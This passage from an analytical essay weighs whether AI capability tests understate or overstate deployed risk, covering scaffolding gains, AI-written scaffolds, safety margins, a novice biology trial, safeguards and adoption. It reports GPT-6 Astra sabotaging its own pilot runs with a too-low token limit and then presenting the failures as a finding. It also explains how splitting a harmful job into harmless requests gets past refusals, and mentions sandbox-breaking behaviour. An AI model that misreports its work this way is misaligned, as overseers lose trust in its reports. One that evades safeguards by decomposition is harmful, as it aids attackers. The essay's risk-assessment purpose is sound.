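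People who believe in a large overhang point out that when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, nobody knew most of what users would later get it to do. Companies put far more work into the next model than into studying the last one. On this view, coding products such as Cursor and Claude Code exist because they get much more out of a model than a simple setup does. To know what a model will do in three years, a tester would have to be better at elicitation than all the engineers who will work on it until then.

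*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the clearest figures supporting the view that capability tests understate risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with the paper's own simple scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model. The simple scaffold already ran the model in a loop with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, so outsiders nearly doubled the score of a model that already had tools. Part of the gain came from knowing the benchmark. The top scaffolds often had separate prompts for finding the bug and writing tests, and they spent more computing power on each problem.

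Sceptics reply that a better model would soon have improved results more than the software did. In 2025 Claude Opus 4 fixed about 67% of the same set of bugs with only a command line, and about 74% with more elaborate software. The newer model with simple software therefore beat the older one with the best scaffold anyone had built for it, and the gap between simple and elaborate software had fallen from 29 points to about 7. METR's work on its GPT-4 scaffold had likewise added much less than OpenAI's post-training. Liu and Han's result also supports the sceptics, since a year of further development on Claude Code made almost no difference to how many hard bugs Claude Opus 5 could fix.

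The sceptics' explanation is that companies now train models by reinforcement learning on enormous numbers of tasks, which does much of what a clever scaffold used to do. They concede that this training works best where a program can check the answer. As a rough upper limit for messier tasks, they propose assuming that better software could make the model as good at them as it is at the tasks it trained on. One sceptic guesses that using vastly more computing power per task might be worth another 6 to 12 months of progress, but would be too expensive to be practical.

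Companies haven't trained models equally hard for every task, though. When Anthropic had Claude run a small shop, the company blamed many of Claude's mistakes on missing scaffolding, such as more careful prompts and easier business tools. Far fewer people had worked on scaffolds for shopkeeping than for code.

Experiments from June 2026 found unused ability of a different kind. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write prompts that would make a smaller model produce poems a hidden judge would score highly. Each poem scored used one unit of a budget. With larger budgets, the agent used a smaller share. When the experimenters told it to keep working each time it tried to stop, it wrote in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half the budget left on average. When they required it to use 95% of the budget, it wasted much of it on huge batches of old prompts.

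Two simple changes worked much better. Whenever the agent tried to finish, the experimenters replaced it with a fresh copy that received its files and a summary. They also added a note saying that high scores were possible and giving general advice on how to search. Together, these changes roughly doubled the score at every budget. For GPT-5.5, adding only the sentences about high scores raised the result from 0.13 to 0.41 at a budget of 1,000.

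This is good evidence that default agents stop too early on open-ended problems. It is weaker evidence about future software, because a tester could have found fixes this simple at release. The note also included the fact that the task could be done, which an attacker trying something new wouldn't know.

The two camps are partly answering different questions. A company has to decide whether to work on scaffolds or wait six months for a better model, but a safety tester needs to know whether later software will raise *this* model's capabilities past a threshold. The arrival of a better model doesn't make that any less likely. The sceptics seem to be right that scaffolds have little left to add in bug repair, but there is much less reason to be confident of that in biology. Even one of the sceptics finds it plausible that a decent elicitation effort could get a lot more help with biological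 weapons out of current models, which would make the open ones more dangerous than they look.

### Forecasting the gain

If testers could predict how much later software will add, they could adjust for it. Davidson and colleagues expected some kinds of gain to run out. For instance, once a system generates many answers and submits the best, there may be little room to improve how it chooses. They expected tools, training data and agent designs to keep improving. They also hoped someone would find an upper limit on the total gain from all enhancements combined, which would show how much more dangerous a released model could become.

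Researchers working on risk assessment later tried to estimate a trend over time from that survey. Their estimates were very rough and involved a good deal of guesswork, and they decided that the data were too thin. They most wanted experiments on how enhancements combine, and direct tests of dangerous abilities instead of general averages.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores directly. They fitted a straight line from the release dates of leading models to their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and then an S-shaped curve from those ratings to scores on each benchmark. They did this once with results from their simple scaffold and once with the best public results added. Their forecasts for January 2026 were:

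| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% |

The simple-scaffold forecast for bug repair was too low, since Claude Opus 4 scored 67%. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering. They also forecast that a 33-point gap between the two kinds of scaffold would persist into 2026, which is several times the gap for Claude Opus 4.

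The gap for hacking was only 11 points, which they attribute to how little work had gone into scaffolds for Cybench. A small gap can therefore mean either that better scaffolds would add little or that few people have tried to build them. It is difficult to know which is true for dangerous skills, because the people trying hardest may not publish their work.

### Scaffolds written by AI

Electric motors took about 45 years to spread through American factories, partly because people had to redesign the machines and buildings by hand. Eloundou and colleagues expected a feedback loop for language models, because these models can help write the software that makes them more useful.

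Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model has no such loop. The user's cost of research, *C*(*T*), depends only on how far the user's own technology has advanced, and a better motor doesn't make it cheaper to design a factory. If a better model does make software cheaper to write, the cost also depends on *z*, the quality of the model, and the user's response to a better model becomes

d*T*/d*z* = (π<sub>*zT*</sub> − *C*<sub>*zT*</sub>) / (*C*<sub>*TT*</sub> − π<sub>*TT*</sub>)

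Here *C*<sub>*zT*</sub> is negative, because each improvement in software costs less when the model is better, so *T* responds more to *z* than before. Suppose the gross payoff is still *zT*, as in the earlier made-up example, but the cost of research is *T*²/(2*z*) instead of *T*²/2. The user now chooses *T* = *z*². When *z* doubles from 1 to 2, *T* rises from 1 to 4 instead of 2, and the gross payoff rises from 1 to 8 instead of 4. A test that held *T* fixed at 1 would still record a gross payoff of only 2.

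In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write scaffolds for other models. At each step, Claude could search the code, scores and full records of every earlier attempt before proposing new versions. A typical run tried about 60 scaffolds. The researchers think the method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved a lot.

One of the models Claude Opus 4.6 wrote scaffolds for was GPT-OSS-120B, the larger version of OpenAI's open model from August 2025. On three classification tasks, the model averaged 27.4% with a plain prompt, 40.9% with the best human-designed scaffold, and 48.6% with Claude's. OpenAI could not have tested the model before release with Claude Opus 4.6, which did not exist yet. The gain varied widely by task. Accuracy at predicting criminal charges from a case description rose from 29% to 45%, but Claude's scaffold was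 slightly worse than the best human-designed one at identifying the substances used to make a given molecule, a chemistry task.

Some of these scaffolds also work for models they weren't written for. A scaffold that Lee and colleagues found for mathematics raised scores on 200 olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models that weren't used in the search. For an attacker, this would mean one person's work could improve several models.

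*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker et al., 2026) measured how well different models improve a scaffold. Each model was given a deliberately crude scaffold and a limited number of trial runs, and its final scaffold was then tested on unseen tasks. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved. Claude Opus 5 scored up to 0.63 on questions about office documents, equivalent to raising accuracy from 34% to about 76%. Its best score on command-line tasks was 0.29, equivalent to raising accuracy from 24% to about 46%.

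GPT models have quickly become better at building software for models. Their score on the office questions rose steadily from 0.03 to 0.49 over five releases. Claude Opus scores moved between 0.37 and 0.59 over five releases, with some declines. So the feedback loop has begun, at least in the sense that some newer models are better at this skill.

It is less clear how much automatic changes add to a scaffold that is already good. The starting scaffolds in Ursekar and colleagues' test were no better than the weakest open-source ones, so there was a lot to fix. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a smaller gain from a stronger start, with automatic changes to the scaffold raising GPT-5.4's score on command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77%. *HarnessCompass* (2026) says that existing methods overfit, producing scaffolds that suit the practice tasks too closely. Ursekar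 and colleagues also saw signs of this, since most final scaffolds did worse on new tasks than their best scores on the practice tasks had suggested.

### Eleven days for Fermat's Last Theorem

A recent example of agents shortening a long job is a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, but for a computer to check it, someone has to write out every step in a language such as Lean. Mathematicians expected this to take years, and *Prove2Me* (2026) mentions that the main human effort had five years of funding. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents finished the job in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean.

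Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the model's ability alone was not enough. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which others. The agents used this map to decide what to prove next. The platform also stored statements and proofs in separate files so that many agents could work at once, and described each statement in ordinary language so that others could find and reuse it.

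If the model was the same throughout, better organisation made the last attempt succeed where earlier ones had failed, although it had a small head start because about 7% of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate, came from those earlier attempts. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, and his collaborators at Columbia University, rather than Claude, designed Prove2Me, the software that organised the work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, humans wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes commented on priorities.

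Anthropic then tried it without the platform. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a run in which agents had only general tools and a shared database, where they claimed tasks and left notes for one another. One agent led and the other 999 helped, with no other instructions on how to organise themselves.

| | August 2026 | Later run |
|---|---|---|
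| Model | Research model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, with occasional human direction | Shared database and code store, one lead agent |
| Starting material | The theorem, the standard Lean library and parts of two earlier projects | 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, definitions and 47 proved lemmas |
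| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About a third as many |

The better model may have made the platform unnecessary, much as code that plans for a model loses its value once the model can plan. The comparison can't establish this, because the team was also far larger and the list of 60 statements gave it a good part of the plan that the first team had needed Prove2Me to work out. Ordinary computer engineering mattered too. When Martin and colleagues ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

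Two further runs would help separate the causes. One would give the older model the new tools and the 60 statements, and the other would start the newer model from what the first team had. There is some independent reason to think organisation still matters. The 1,000 agents had a leader from the start, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate well when one can use another like a tool, but struggle when they have to work as long-lived equals with no clear hierarchy.

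Proofs also suit this kind of teamwork unusually well because Lean checks every step, so an agent can safely build on the work of hundreds of others without reading it. Hacking has a similar check, since an exploit either works or doesn't, and the attacker often finds out at once. A plan for a biological weapon has no such automatic check. Agents that build their own software are therefore likely to shorten the delay much more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

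### Safety margins and re-testing

Since nobody can test software that doesn't exist yet, Davidson and colleagues recommend leaving a safety margin by applying safeguards at a lower score than the one thought to be dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and the threshold as reached if it passed half the tasks. A model could therefore reach the threshold with an average success rate of 5% across all the tasks.

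The margin should be wider if the company tests less often. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, new software adds 2 percentage points a month, and the company needs a month after a test to put safeguards in place. The margin then has to be 2 percentage points for each month between tests, plus 2 more for the month it takes to add safeguards.

| Time between tests | Gain to allow for | Safeguards apply from |
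|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 points | 52% |
| 6 months | 14 points | 46% |
| 12 months | 26 points | 34% |

A developer can't recall an open-weight model after later tests, so the margin has to cover everything that software will ever add. Past cases suggest very different margins. METR's better scaffold added 8 points to GPT-4's score, and a margin of that size would put the limit for release at 52%. Outsiders added 29 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, which would put the limit at 31%. A model that scored 40% could be released under the first limit but not the second. Neither gain was on hacking tasks.

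Companies say little about how they choose an allowance for later enhancements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework only 25% for how it handles them. That framework mentions a safety buffer and says the company may test more often or change its alert levels if progress outpaces the buffer. The assessment calls for details of which enhancements the company assumed and what forecasts it made to check that the buffer was wide enough. It also says that reasoning models may need a different allowance, since users can often improve them just by paying for more computation.

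A margin can also be too wide. If software adds only 8 points but the company allows for 29, every model that scores between 31% and 52% gets restrictions it didn't need. Stricter safeguards block some harmless requests, and security teams may lose a tool for finding and fixing their own flaws. If nearly every new model falls in that range, the threshold no longer shows which ones deserve attention, and the company will be tempted to drop it. The company can correct a hosted model's margin in either direction at the next test, but for an open model it can correct only a margin that was too wide, by releasing the weights later. That is a good reason to err on the side of caution with open models.

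More information would allow a narrower margin. One proposal is to test models for abilities that make scaffolds effective, such as noticing and correcting their own errors. A company could then restrict a model that does this well to customers whose scaffolds it can examine. Skill at building scaffolds, which Ursekar and colleagues tested, might be another early warning.

The margin should also depend on how hard the testers tried. Suppose a thorough team gets a model to score 50% on a test, and a less thorough team gets the same model to score 42%. If safeguards are required from 46%, only the thorough team has to add them, even though later software has less room to raise its score. A margin therefore rewards weak testing unless companies have to widen it when they have put little work into elicitation.

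## What makes deployed risk lower than test scores suggest

A safety margin guards against test scores that understate a system's risk. But scores can also overstate it, if the people who get hold of the system can't use the information it provides or if something else in deployment stops them. The argument's fourth premise is that no such factor lowers risk by as much as added software raises it.

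### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners do hands-on biology. In summer 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The target virus is a common research tool that is not known to cause disease.

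Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Neither group was given a protocol, so both had to work out the method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether a person completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with the models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). Across all participants, the groups didn't differ significantly on any single task either. Growing cells came closest to significance, with 68.8% succeeding with the models and 55.3% without. The difference on that task was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

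In benchmarks from the same period, by contrast, leading models were outperforming experts on tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues chose the models for the trial because of such scores. They planned for the models to more than double the completion rate, with about 40% completing the work with the models and 19% without. Experts and experienced forecasters also predicted that the rate would more than double, with 27% completing it with the models and 12% without.

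This may be partly because specialists write the benchmark questions. A beginner doesn't know which question to ask and can't tell when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and people with access to the models requested the correct materials no more often than people without it. Some of the work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

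The trial could have missed a real benefit, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The results therefore make a very large benefit to beginners unlikely but are consistent with a modest one.

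It doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with the same models. Trained biologists can ask precise questions and reject bad answers, though they also need less help. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that models have also improved a great deal since then.

Hong and colleagues add that their result does not estimate the worst case, or what happens once people build further tools around the models. They mention newer systems made for biology that produce fewer errors in sequence analysis, where many participants got stuck. Because some of the relevant software came later, the trial can't show that human limits reduce risk more than complementary software increases it. However, the trial provided a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

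### Unreliable models and rejected work

A model that can do a task may still sometimes fail at it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated runs and close variants of a question. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these results don't give the error rate for easy questions in general.

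A score on single steps can greatly overstate what an agent can finish, because small error rates compound over long tasks. If each step of a 50-step task succeeds 97% of the time and one failure ruins the whole task, the agent finishes only 22% of the time.

But added software can undo much of this. If the scaffold detects each failed step and retries it once, and the second try is independent of the first, the 22% success rate rises to 96%. This only works if the system can detect a failure, which is easier in hacking than in laboratory work. Kelly and colleagues deliberately left out tools and agent scaffolds, so a deployed system may be more reliable than their results suggest.

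Consistency also matters more to a hospital than to an attacker. When Kelly and colleagues gave the same five models four tries and counted a question as solved if any try was right, all five scored 100%. An attacker looking for a flaw in a downloaded program can fail 50 times with little consequence, but for one already inside a company's network, a clumsy attempt may set off an alarm. Unreliability therefore offers some protection against intrusions that need stealth and against laboratory work, but little against offline searches for flaws.

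Models also score lower on real work than on benchmarks. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still consider this a failure, since every piece of work would have been rejected or sent back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

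A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports that again none met the standard, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. These tasks required models to use tools and gather context, so missing software does not obviously explain the low scores.

This shortfall is shrinking, however. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, and human judges compare their work with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as quality that a paying client would accept. When the index launched, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Eight months later, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that Claude Fable 5 met it on 16.1%.

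A client's standard is also the wrong one for many harms. A client would reject a cluttered chart, but a fraudulent email only has to fool one recipient, and an exploit can be badly written and still work. Failures of judgement like GPT-6 Astra's would matter more to someone who wanted an agent to plan and run a long operation without supervision.

### When AI slowed developers down

The best-known evidence that tests overstate usefulness is now mostly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks from their own projects, randomly assigning whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval: 2% to 39%), although the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

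METR began a larger trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). The ten who had taken part before took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, though neither result was distinguishable from zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others.

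Self-reported gains are much bigger, as they were in 2025. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they were mindful of the earlier gap between believed and measured gains.

Risk depends on how much the gains from AI vary between people, as well as on the average gain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data from the second trial and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 25% for the developer who gained most. Even 25% is modest, though the trial probably missed the heaviest users. The developers also all worked on code they already knew, which left less for a model to add. Attackers usually start with unfamiliar code, so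 the 2025 slowdown is not strong evidence that AI would slow attackers down.

### Safeguards on hosted models

A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers that block them, watch accounts for signs of misuse and limit who gets access. Capability testers often switch these protections off, so a model may score high on capabilities that ordinary customers cannot use.

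It is hard to tell from published figures how many harmful attempts the safeguards stop. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that blocked requests fell by 55% in early tests with Claude Fable 5.2, yet Anthropic considers the protection no weaker than before. If both are true and the requests were comparable, more than half of the earlier blocks prevented no harm. The number of blocked requests is therefore a poor measure of prevented harm.

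The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that refusals can ever be the main defence. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of an attacker who wants to trick a company's employee by email. The attacker's program has the model collect public information about staff, choose a target and write a persuasive message. Each step could be ordinary marketing. The information that makes the sequence harmful is only in the attacker's code, and the model never receives it.

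Complementary software can make a system more effective and also weaken the model's refusals, by splitting a harmful job into harmless-looking requests. This is a serious problem for critics of the fourth premise, whose argument requires safeguards to stay as effective while the software improves. A company that monitors an account over weeks is more likely to recognise the pattern than a model that receives one request, but the attacker can spread the steps over several companies' models.

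Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) quotes them comparing a model that can't be misused with "a computer that can't be used for bad things". A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket statement. It argues that some protections make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement. That seems right, because a model that never learned a dangerous skill lacks it in every product built on it, unless someone retrains the model or supplies the skill through a tool.

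The claim that danger depends on context implies that tests of bare models can't measure it, but not that they understate it. The context includes spam filters, which can reduce the danger, as well as agent loops, which can increase it.

None of these protections apply to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model and can retrain it to stop refusing. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. On current trends, safeguards on a hosted model therefore delay general access to a given level of hacking skill by about half a year. The delay helps if defenders use it to fix the vulnerabilities the model can find.

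### Slow adoption and fast misusers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI will change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They distinguish progress in methods, such as a better language model, from the products people build with those methods and from the adoption of those products. They think benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. On a slide in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the same work, Narayanan describes a big gap between models and products.

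In an August 2024 survey, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, partly because regulators require caution and partly because products work less well than expected. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was relying on a diagnosis the doctor had already made.

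Some of this is now out of date. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that adoption is slow in safety-critical work, but still argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much change AI will bring.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the average speed of adoption, risk may depend on the fastest capable misuser. Suppose 20 criminal groups could carry out some serious attack with AI, and each has a 10% chance of adopting the tools it needs in a given year, independently of the others. Adoption would look slow, with an average of two groups adopting in the first year, but the chance that at least one does is 88%. Many of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe also don't apply to criminals, who need no regulator's approval and can abandon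 a failed tool without compensating anyone it harmed.

The reply is strongest for harms where one success is a disaster. For fraud or spam, the total damage depends on how many people use AI for them and how often, so slow adoption does limit the damage.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 27 reported AI-assisted attacks for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The AI did some of the attack work itself in 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%). These are counts of published reports, so the increase may reflect journalists and security firms looking harder, which they had more reason to do in 2026.

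Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of US adults who experienced a cyber incident. This doesn't rule out a hundred extra attacks on companies, which a poll of the public is unlikely to pick up, and three months is a short time. Still, if powerful models had quickly set off a wave of attacks on individuals, some sign of it should have appeared by September.

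Such a result would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later commentary on the essay, argues that nobody can predict a technology's effects on society from the technology alone. Many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, but the guide says this has not materialised. Most observers did not expect the harm that some users suffered from chatbots that flattered them.

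### Defenders build software too

Innovational complementarity applies to defenders as much as to attackers, because a better model makes it more worthwhile to build software that finds and repairs flaws. Google, for example, added language models to its tools for testing open-source programs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders often gain more than attackers, because they can examine their own systems and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

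The effect is now large enough to measure. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic's Mythos model. The rise followed Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that used the model to find flaws in widely used software.

After a flaw is disclosed, someone has to write a fix and every user has to install it. Until they do, attackers can also use the announcement to find the flaw. Large software companies can finish this work in days, but a small hospital with old equipment may take years or never do it. So the same burst of discoveries could make well-run systems safer and neglected ones more exposed, at least for a while.

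In biology, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where people buy materials, for instance by screening orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and AI could improve that screening. The novice trial supplied the materials, so it did not test this defence. There is not yet a measure of how much AI has strengthened biological defences comparable to the count of software flaws.

### Which way the error runs

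As a made-up example, suppose a bare model succeeds at a harmful task in 10% of attempts, and people make 1,000 attempts a year. Based on the test alone, we would expect 100 successful attacks. If added software doubles the success rate to 20%, we would expect 200. Safeguards would then stop some of those 200.

| Share stopped by safeguards | Successful attacks | The estimate of 100 is |
|---|---|---|
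| 0% | 200 | half the true number |
| 30% | 140 | too low |
| 50% | 100 | correct |
| 80% | 40 | two and a half times too high |

If software multiplies success by *m* and safeguards stop a share *s* of successful attempts, the true number of successes is *m*(1 − *s*) times the estimate. The two effects cancel when *s* = 1 − 1/*m*. METR's better scaffold raised GPT-4's success rate from 30% to 38%, and safeguards would offset a gain of that size if they stopped 21% of successful attempts. The Project Naptime scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one kind of software flaw from 5% to 71%, and safeguards would have to stop 93% of successful attempts to offset that.

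The average share of attacks that safeguards stop also depends on which models attackers use. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, and 20% would succeed with the added software and no safeguards. The hosted model's safeguards stop 80% of those successes, but half of the attackers move to an open-weight model with no safeguards. If the open model is just as good, 20 attacks succeed on the hosted model and 100 on the open one, for a total of 120, so the bare-model estimate is too low again. If the open model is weaker and only 12% of attempts on it succeed even with the added software, the total is 80 and the estimate is too high.
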